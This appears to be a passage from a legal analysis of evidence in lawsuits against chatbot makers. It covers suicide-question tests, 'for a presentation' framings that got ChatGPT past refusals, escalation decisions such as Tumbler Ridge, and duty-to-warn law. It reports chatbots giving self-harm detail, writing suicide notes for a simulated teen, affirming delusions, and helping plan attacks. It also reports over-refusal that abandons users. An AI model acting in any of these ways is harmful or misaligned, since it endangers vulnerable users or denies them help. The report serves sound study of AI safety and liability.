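Ryan McBain and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked 13 mental health clinicians to rate the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and coded all 9,000 replies as direct or not. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) reports that no chatbot directly answered any very-high-risk question. But on high-risk questions, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude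 69% and Gemini 20%.

ChatGPT answered only 73% of low-risk questions, a smaller share than of high-risk questions, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). ChatGPT often did not directly answer a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

A direct answer is not always dangerous. The clinicians rated a question about the easiest way to buy a gun in the United States as medium risk, and most people who ask it are probably not suicidal. Asking each question 100 times shows how consistent a chatbot is, but the high-risk results still rest on only five questions. ChatGPT could have scored about 78% by nearly always answering four of them and nearly always refusing the fifth.

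The perfect score on the most dangerous questions also does not rule out failures. By the rule of three, a chatbot that refuses a question 100 times in a row could still fail on it up to 3% of the time. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* reports that journalists who reused the RAND questions got answers to some in the very-high-risk group.

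Associated Press' *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries* (2025) notes that RAND's study came out on the day the Raines sued. That was four months after Adam's death, too late to warn OpenAI. But McBain's team tested the chatbots in late 2024, while Adam was using ChatGPT. The Raines could argue that if outsiders could find the problem with 30 questions, OpenAI could have found it too. OpenAI would answer that the team tested a smaller model. A review of the research by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), identifies that model as GPT-4o mini.

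### Accounts posing as 13-year-olds

*Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a test closer to how a teenager might use ChatGPT. Researchers opened three accounts registered to invented 13-year-olds. From each account they sent 20 prompts, on self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, in a conversation of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers easily got an answer by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation. After 72 minutes, ChatGPT had written a set of suicide notes for one of the invented children.

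The researchers then sent all 60 prompts to OpenAI's API 20 times each and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies, or 53%, to be harmful. They counted as harmful any answer that "could result in injury or unsafe behavior". Some prompts were about overdoses, but others were about whether steroids make people taller or whether picking at skin slows healing, so a defence lawyer would examine each prompt separately. The researchers also seem to have sent the API prompts without the accounts' registered ages, so the 53% may not reflect how ChatGPT responds to a user registered as 13.

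The recorded conversations are better evidence because a jury can read them and decide what is harmful. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then a detailed, personalised plan, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

The app gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts, while the API did so at least once for only 36, even with 20 attempts at each. The Center suspects that hidden instructions made the app more compliant, but its researchers also pressed the app after refusals and followed up on its suggestions. By contrast, when Anthropic tested Claude on self-harm, its consumer site scored far better than the model alone. An expert witness should therefore test the product the claimant used rather than a more convenient version of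 the same model.

In Canada, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) found harmful-answer rates from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer one. Part of that gap may reflect differences between companies, since the audit could test Meta AI only as a consumer product.

### Newer models, same prompts

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) reran both tests on three later OpenAI models and on Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

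| Model | Direct answers to RAND's high-risk questions | Harmful replies to the Center's self-harm prompts | Same prompts, "for a presentation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.6% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.8% | 44% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | 29% | 23% |
| Ash | 0% | 0.4% | 10% |

GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions about as often as the version of ChatGPT that RAND tested in 2024, and more than twice as often as GPT-5. The researchers used the API without ChatGPT's system prompt, so the figures do not establish that the same was true in the app. If it was, someone harmed by GPT-5.1 could cite GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, as a safer alternative design.

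Ash's scores look excellent, but it directly answered only about 5% of the very-low-risk questions, such as requests for suicide statistics. A company defending its design under the risk-benefit test could fairly argue that an assistant that avoids nearly every question on a subject is of little use to students, nurses or worried relatives.

In March 2026 the Center and CNN published a similar test on violence, in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. Eight of ten popular chatbots were willing to help plan attacks, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" them, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Comparisons like this could help a claimant argue under *The T. J. Hooper* that most of the industry fell short.

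### Conversations with simulated users

Tests that use single questions don't reproduce the long conversations at issue in most of the lawsuits. In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, reported on more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. But most still helped too readily with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent.

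The same reply often contained both a suggestion to seek support and the harmful material. An expert in the Raine case would therefore have to check what else was in the replies that OpenAI counts as referrals.

OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. This probably improved the simulations, but it meant that Transluce relied on the companies to choose what to share. Claimants may be more interested in the scans than in the results, because the scans suggest that both companies could search their users' chats for signs of crisis.

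Refusing to talk can also do harm. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that an open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of risk. They consider this poor clinical practice because a user may feel abandoned. RAND's coding would count many of these replies as "nondirect" answers, which its clinicians' ratings suggest are the better response to dangerous questions. A company's expert could therefore use RAND's method to defend the same reply that a family's expert criticises using Judd's.

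### A trial with real people

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested people as well as models in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge.

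When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. The user's first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

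After a trial like this, incomplete descriptions of symptoms are foreseeable, and an assistant could ask more questions before it answers. A claimant could make both points if a company used these results to blame users for describing their symptoms badly. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before releasing a medical assistant, and a claimant's expert could cite such testing as a reasonable precaution.

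This study is the strongest of the studies on causation because it had a control group. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among chatbot users, so using a chatbot seems to have made people worse at that task. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action, and injuries to patients usually come from choosing the wrong one. In a suit like the Florida pastor's, OpenAI could therefore argue that he might have delayed treatment just as long after an ordinary web search. That argument is limited because the participants were not ill and had no long history with an assistant they trusted, and because the models date from 2024.

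The trial also casts doubt on tests with simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the scores were higher and only weakly matched those of the human participants. Transluce's more realistic simulations may do better, but the simulated users are still models. Real users seem to fail in ways that simulated ones don't, so a developer that relies only on simulations may underestimate the risk.

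### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) calculates that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the suicidal planning or intent group includes over a million people a week. The figure for psychosis or mania would be about 560,000.

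OpenAI warns that it is hard to measure something so rare. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide, and that a classifier finds 900 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. More than half of the users it flagged, 999 people, would not be at risk, and a company that counted flags would estimate nearly twice the true rate. The classifier would also miss some users who only hint at their plans, which would lower the estimate.

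Even if the estimate is off by half, OpenAI can hardly argue today that it cannot foresee suicidal users. But OpenAI announced the estimate six months after Adam Raine died, so his parents would need earlier drafts of the analysis, or the data behind it, to show what the company knew before his death.

These figures cannot establish causation because they have no comparison group. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using an assistant. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a survey in which 5.2% of American adults reported serious suicidal thoughts. Some of the million ChatGPT users in the figures may be alive partly because it answered them.

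OpenAI reported that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm in live traffic had fallen by an estimated 65%, but it did not report how many remained, which is the number that would help claimants most. If 1% of 1.2 million people a week still got an undesired reply, that would be 12,000 people.

Slingshot AI's staff and their co-authors show how a company could measure this. They sampled 20,000 real conversations with Ash and used a language model to pick out possible mentions of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the ones that Ash's safety classifier had not flagged and confirmed that it had missed 80. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of these, but not in the other three, which all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The true number of misses may be higher, since clinicians did not read the conversations that the language model had not picked out. But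 an audit like this costs little enough that a much larger company would struggle to call it impractical.

### Mock juries

Psychologists and lawyers have also tested how jurors might assign blame. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants blamed the radiologist more if an AI tool had spotted the abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Telling participants how often the tool made mistakes reduced the blame, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

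In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the scan was read once, compared with 53% when it was read twice, although the mistake and the injury were the same in both cases.

None of these radiology experiments involved an AI assistant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* is more relevant because its mock-juror study covered deployers and users of generative AI. Still, a radiologist who overrules a correct warning is somewhat like OpenAI, whose classifier flagged 377 messages from one boy and which allegedly did nothing. If jurors react the same way to both, OpenAI would want them to hear how often the classifier raises false alarms. The comparison fails if no employee saw the flags, though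 jurors might blame the company for that too.

Lawyers would not normally show such research to a jury. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the follow-up, says it can help people decide whether to settle, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

### How judges screen expert evidence

In an American federal court, a judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough before the jury hears the opinion. The Supreme Court set out the approach in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Judges ask whether the theory has been tested and peer reviewed, how often the method goes wrong, what standards control its use and whether other scientists accept it. Under the current Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

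An expert's opinion must also follow from the data. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. California's courts, which are hearing the coordinated ChatGPT cases, have their own rules. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), judges exclude speculative opinions. New scientific techniques must also be generally accepted.

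| Design | Foreseeability | General causation | Specific causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Good for the version tested | Shows dangerous replies, not injuries | Useful only if the expert reruns the claimant's own conversation |
| Simulated conversations | Good for failures that develop slowly | No real person reads the replies | Same as for repeated questions |
| Randomised trial | Good for misunderstandings by users | The best design, but only for the outcome it measured | Shows an average effect, not what happened to one person |
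| Usage figures | Good for how many users are at risk | No comparison group | None |
| Mock juries | None | None | None |

RAND's study would probably pass the screening as evidence that ChatGPT answered certain questions, because anyone can repeat it. An expert who cited it to show that those answers cause suicides would face an objection under *Joiner*. The Center's 53% figure is more open to challenge, because a campaign group's staff decided which replies were harmful. A claimant could address that by having clinicians regrade the replies without knowing who commissioned the work.

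She may not have to prove that the 53% figure is right if she offers the Center's report only to show that OpenAI had received a warning by August 2025. OpenAI would then have to explain what it did about the warning.

### Doubling the risk

Proving general causation for suicide would take a study that compares similar people with and without the suspected cause. When *Daubert* went back to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the appeal court applied California law and required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. If R is the risk with the cause divided by the risk without it, the share of injuries among exposed people that the cause accounts for is

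(R − 1) / R

Suppose that, in a year, 10 of every 100,000 vulnerable users of a safe version of an assistant die by suicide, as do 15 of every 100,000 similar users of a faulty version. The ratio of the two rates, R, is 1.5, so the fault accounts for one in three deaths among users of the faulty version. An expert with only this study could not say that the fault probably caused any particular death. If the faulty version's rate were 25 per 100,000, R would be 2.5 and the fault would account for 60% of those deaths, so the expert could say that it more likely than not caused a particular one.

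The formula gives an average for the whole group, but the log may show that one user was very different from the average. The Ninth Circuit accepted that other evidence could make up for a smaller increase in risk. Families might also argue that jurors don't need epidemiology to understand how one party can talk another into something, though a company would reply that this assumes what the families have to prove.

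Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal people at random to a dangerous assistant, but companies often release an update to some users before others, and the two groups can be compared afterwards. If self-harm flags rose sharply only among users who already had the update, that would be better evidence of general causation than any outside test, and claimants should request these data in discovery. The flags record what users wrote, so the comparison would not show whether more of them came to harm.

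Companies have the same difficulty proving that their chatbots help users. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts, according to Elbarbary and colleagues, who rate the survey as at high risk of bias. That 3% is about 30 people's own accounts, with no comparison group, which is no better proof of causation than a list of cases in which users came to harm.

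For specific causation, an expert typically lists the plausible causes of the injury and tries to rule out all but one. Judges usually allow this only if there is already good evidence that the remaining cause can produce such an injury. Suicide is particularly hard to analyze this way. Elbarbary and colleagues note that the traditional method of predicting it from known risk factors does only slightly better than chance. An expert who is certain that someone would have lived without the assistant, or would have died anyway, is therefore probably overconfident.

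Plaintiffs in the medical-advice suits avoid most of this difficulty. Doctors know what can happen when someone with epilepsy stops taking her seizure medication, so her parents can prove general causation with ordinary medical evidence.

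## Records of escalation to people, families and police

Escalation means passing a conversation or a user from the automated system to a crisis line, a human reviewer, a relative or the police. A stored classifier score proves at most that software detected a danger. If an employee then read the conversation and decided what to do, a claimant can try to prove what the company's staff knew about that user. Test results and usage statistics cannot show this.

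### Six steps and their records

| Step | Record | What a court could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The flag, with its time, category and score | When the system first rated the user as dangerous |
| Crisis referral in the chat | The message the user saw, such as a hotline number | Whether the help was suitable and available in the user's country |
| Human review | The reviewer's name and training, and the messages they opened | Whether anyone read enough to judge |
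| Decision | The rule in force that day, the reasons and any disagreement | Who decided, and why |
| Outside contact | The message to a relative or the police, and the reply | What others knew, and when |
| Follow-up | Later checks on the user, including searches for new accounts | Whether the company noticed that the danger had grown |

Some statutes now require companion chatbots to have a protocol for the second step, which software can carry out alone. The later steps need staff, and companies differ over when to involve them. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its reviewers might tell the police about an imminent threat to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. The parental controls it introduced the next month can alert a parent if a teenager seems to be in acute distress.

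When the user is an adult, the company has no parent's account to alert. In *Gavalas*, the family counts 38 flags on Jonathan's account. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) says that they came within five weeks and that Google never restricted the account, although Jonathan reportedly uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying. Google would have to defend either a system without reviewers, if nobody looked at the flags, or the judgement of the person who did. Lior suggests that adults could name an emergency contact when they start using an assistant. That would answer much of the privacy objection, because the user would have chosen who hears about a crisis, but the people most at risk may have nobody to name.

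### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known escalation decision concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

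The Journal reported that staff had debated whether to call the police. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Some of the suits say that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies these claims (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

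Both sides' accounts could be partly true, because reviewers can recommend a referral and a manager can still honestly conclude that the case falls short of the threshold. A proper record of the decision would settle much of the dispute. A note that she had named no target or date would support OpenAI, while a message about how a police report would look in the press would support the plaintiffs and could expose the company to punitive damages.

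After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at the town's secondary school before killing herself. According to the Government of British Columbia, the dead included an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and 27 other people were wounded.

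Altman later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. The apology is weak evidence of fault, since nobody disputes that OpenAI did not report the account, and people can regret a decision that was reasonable when they made it. O'Leary's letter is more useful to the plaintiffs. She wrote that, under its newer rules, OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement".

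Victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. Thirty new plaintiffs, some of them survivors, brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province filed its own suit in October. By November the total had reached 41, including one from the local school district.

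### Two rounds of motions

OpenAI has asked for dismissal on two grounds. In September it argued that the suits belonged in British Columbia because the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Weichel reports that it also said the witnesses and records were there. The questions about local institutions suggest that OpenAI may later argue that others had better chances to stop the shooter.

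The individual plaintiffs answered on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. They added that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument about witnesses, because their main complaint concerns a decision by OpenAI's staff. But a court would also need Canadian police officers to explain what they would have done with a warning.

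The second motion, filed on 18 November, contains the refusal counts made public in December. In it, OpenAI and Altman argue that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The First Amendment argument is relevant to the allegation that ChatGPT gave the shooter advice. It is much less relevant to the failure to call the police, because the plaintiffs could complain about that failure even if ChatGPT had refused every prompt. Public reports up to early December mention no ruling on either motion.

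### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's violence. The main exceptions are defendants who helped create the danger and those with a special relationship to the attacker or the victim.

The leading case on special relationships began when Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They concluded that he needed confinement and notified the campus police. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He killed her, and her parents sued.

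In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police had also heard about the threat, but the court held that they owed the victim no duty because they had no special relationship with her or the patient. The case reached the court on a demurrer, so the judges did not decide whether the therapists had been careless.

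California put the rule into a statute in 1985. Since 2013, therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit them to, and four that do neither.

A duty to warn normally requires an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened a particular child. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have to deal with that case if California law applies. Their claim may depend heavily on whether the shooter named her relatives, the school or a pupil in her messages before the ban.

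### Should the duty extend to AI companies?

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like a therapist's because ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that "neither defendants nor ChatGPT" are licensed psychotherapists under California law. That is a good answer to a claim under the statute, but the court in *Tarasoff* recognised a special relationship nine years before the statute existed, and judges could recognise a new one.

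Lior supports a narrow duty to warn and sees the Tumbler Ridge case as relatively straightforward, because a classifier flagged the account and people reviewed it. She also argues that a warning does less harm here than in therapy, where it breaks the confidentiality therapists owe their patients. The law protects chats with an assistant much less. A duty to warn falls under ordinary negligence, so a court would not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or find the flaw inside a model that nobody fully understands.

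One weakness of the confidentiality argument is that people confide in assistants because the conversation feels private, whether or not the law protects it, and some will stop if they think a stranger may call the police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, adds that a reporting duty would be hard to confine to chatbots. The same standards would presumably apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and users could face police investigations over something they wrote in private.

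Violence is also hard to predict, even for trained therapists, who can question the patient face to face. A reviewer at an AI company sees only text and may not know whether the writer is planning an attack, drafting a novel or venting. But the reviewer can reread exactly what the user wrote over several months, whereas a therapist works from memory and notes.

A court could limit the duty to cases where an employee has already concluded that a user is seriously dangerous. This would require no new surveillance, but a company could avoid the duty by having no reviewers. *Tarasoff* avoids this problem by including dangers that the therapist *should* have recognised, but the same standard could require an AI company to search everyone's conversations. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness, since companies know that such harm occurs. That seems right for a company that switched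 off its classifier after a lawsuit, but less clear for a small deployer that never had one.

Geist thinks OpenAI should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them. This is fair to employees who applied the rule they had, but a court would also ask whether the rule was reasonable. By the reasoning of *The T. J. Hooper*, a company cannot set its own standard of care by adopting a high threshold for escalation and following it.

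Plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff* if they can prove that ChatGPT made the danger worse. Mother Jones reported that the chatbot told the shooter how to make a 3D-printed gun, according to IT之家. A company that helped arm someone is no longer a bystander, though the plaintiffs would have to show that the advice contributed to the attack.

### A victim who told the company

In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court to keep her former boyfriend from using ChatGPT. Her complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), says he believed he had found a cure for sleep apnea and ChatGPT rated him a "level 10 in sanity". It also says he used ChatGPT to write clinical-looking reports about her supposed psychological defects, which he sent to her family, friends and clients.

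In August 2025 OpenAI's system flagged the user for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. The complaint says that an employee reviewed the deactivation the next day, decided it was a mistake and restored his access. Doe's application for an emergency order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), says that he first appealed and OpenAI upheld the ban after a careful review, then reversed its decision a day later and apologised to him for the inconvenience. If so, Doe's lawyers will want to know why OpenAI changed its decision and who recorded the reason.

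On 13 November 2025 Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but by her account it did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, then ordered his release because of a procedural failure by the state.

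OpenAI told the court that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of "the situation", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI may have first learned of the user's release that day, but Doe says she had told the company about the stalking almost five months earlier. She sued the day after the suspension. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs within four days. The order was a temporary precaution and did not find OpenAI at fault.

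Unlike in *Thompson*, Doe's report named both the dangerous user and the victim. Her main theory, *negligent entrustment*, also differs from a therapist's duty. It can make someone liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. If OpenAI restored a dangerous man's access, she can complain about that action as well as its failure to act.

The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that most of her claims will succeed. They mainly concern emotional distress without physical injury, which negligence law compensates only in narrow circumstances, and courts have often held that the First Amendment bars negligence claims over the content of speech. Doe had not sued for defamation over the false reports, but that claim might have a better chance. The blog also objects that the order cut off ChatGPT access for a man who was not a party to the case and could not defend his right to use it. OpenAI could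 have closed his account voluntarily without raising that problem.

Doe's complaint cites a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violence. The same blog infers from the exhibits that the conversation was probably about the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives the fetus of oxygen. A reviewer who saw only the title could have called the police over a medical delusion. The record of a review should therefore list the messages the reviewer opened as well as the verdict. Doe has asked the court to require OpenAI to keep past flags and to document the justification whenever it reverses one.

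### Florida State University

OpenAI says it had much less warning of the shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people on 17 April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued after state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information about times, places, guns and ammunition, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. According to Law360, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

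Joshi says that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. That claim may help her argue that ChatGPT should have had better safeguards against helping attackers. A duty to call the police requires more specific knowledge, because the police can't act on a general warning that some user will eventually commit a crime.

Escalation records would show how strong OpenAI's defence is. If no classifier flagged the gunman, an expert could run the tools OpenAI had in April 2025 on his conversations to see whether they should have flagged him. If a classifier flagged him but nobody read the flag, the question would be whether OpenAI had enough reviewers. If an employee read it, OpenAI would be in much the same position as in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

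### How many false alarms?

Planned attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 100 million users are planning a serious attack in a given year, and a detector flags 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and clears 99.9% of everyone else (its *specificity*).

It flags 90 planners and misses ten. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 users, or about 100,000 people. The chance that a flagged user is a planner is therefore

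90 / (90 + 100,000) ≈ 0.09%

or about one in 1,100. No court should require a company to report every flag to the police, who would have to investigate more than a thousand people to find one planner.

Human review changes the figures a great deal. At ten minutes each, 100,000 reviews would take ten people about a year, which a large company can easily afford. The result depends on how sure the reviewers must be before they refer someone. The rates below are also invented.

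| Referral rule | Planners referred | Other people referred | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refers 50% of flagged planners and 0.1% of false alarms | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Moderate: refers 80% and 1% | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Loose: refers 90% and 5% | 81 | 5,000 | 2% |

Moving from the strict rule to the moderate one catches 27 more planners and sends the police to 900 more innocent people, or about 33 for each additional planner. Moving from the moderate rule to the loose one catches only nine more planners and sends the police to 4,000 more innocent people, or about 440 for each. The first change looks worthwhile if a referral usually leads to a phone call or a polite visit, but less so if armed officers turn up at the home of someone with a mental illness. The company therefore needs to know, and should record, how the police respond to its referrals.

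OpenAI can use the first calculation to defend having a threshold, but it is of little use for an account that people have already reviewed. If two trained employees did conclude that the Tumbler Ridge shooter was a credible threat, the relevant chance is the share of such conclusions that prove correct. That share might be one in three or one in 50, and OpenAI's past referrals are probably the best evidence of it. Even a chance of one in 50 could justify a call under the Hand formula when several lives could be lost.

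The plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. They would need evidence that the police would have acted on a warning at the time of the ban in June 2025, for example by removing guns from the home, and that this would have prevented the attack eight months later, in February 2026.

### Changes to the referral rules

OpenAI's old threshold was strict, but two sources word it differently. Geist quotes it as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", while O'Leary's letter refers to "credible and imminent planning". The difference could matter, since someone can pose an imminent risk without writing down a plan. A court would want the text that the reviewers were using in June 2025.

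According to O'Leary, OpenAI later made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. In the letter, OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its automated systems' thresholds.

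The date the new criteria took effect could matter in court. Global News asked OpenAI for it and got no answer. O'Leary wrote on 26 February 2026, 16 days after the shooting, that work with experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago". If the new rules were in force before the shooting, Rule 407, which restricts evidence of later fixes, would not keep them out of a federal trial. The plaintiffs could then ask why OpenAI did not apply the new rules to accounts it had recently banned for violence. OpenAI might answer that companies will be slower to improve their rules if every improvement obliges them to reopen old cases. That concern is reasonable for millions of old flags, but not for the few accounts that employees had considered reporting to the police.

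After speaking to Altman, Solomon said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under the new standard and report any that met it to Canadian police. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

More flexible criteria will also produce more false alarms, unless the experts are much better than the earlier reviewers at telling planners from other users. Geist wants companies to publish their escalation standards and the number of reports they make to the police each year. Outsiders could then see whether referrals had risen, but to judge whether the new threshold was better, they would also need to know how many referrals led to an arrest or to treatment.

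### Handover to staff in customer service

A shop's AI assistant seldom has reason to call the police. It usually escalates by handing the chat to an employee, because the customer asks for a person, the assistant cannot answer, or the shop reserves the subject for staff. Only the shop can provide that employee, so a failed handover is mainly the responsibility of the shop, as deployer, and not of the model's developer.

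The hardware shop could have sent every question about mixing cleaning products to an employee. The handover log would then record whether this rule worked that day, how long the customer waited and what the employee could see. An employee who sees only the summary "customer asks about limescale" may not realise that the assistant has just called a dangerous mixture safe. If the employee read the whole chat and corrected the answer before the customer mixed the bottles, the shop has a strong defence on causation. If the customer gave up after waiting 40 minutes, the log proves that the shop knew the question needed a person and did not provide one.

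Waiting for an employee is also the wrong response once someone is hurt. A customer who writes that her eyes are burning needs an immediate message telling her to get into fresh air and call the emergency services.

Many businesses measure how many chats their assistant completes without staff, because each handover costs money. Setting a target for this number is legitimate, but it would look bad in court if a manager had removed the rule about cleaning products to meet the target. The claimant could compare the money saved on handovers with the cost of her injury.

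Escalating a complaint to a person does not help the company if that person cannot fix the problem. Air Canada's representative admitted the chatbot's mistake to Moffatt but did not get the refund paid, so this only gave Moffatt an admission to use at the tribunal. An employee at the hardware shop who sees a dangerous answer should be able to stop the assistant from answering questions on that topic immediately. Someone should then search the logs for other customers who got the same answer and warn them.

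## Laws that require, presume from or reward documentation

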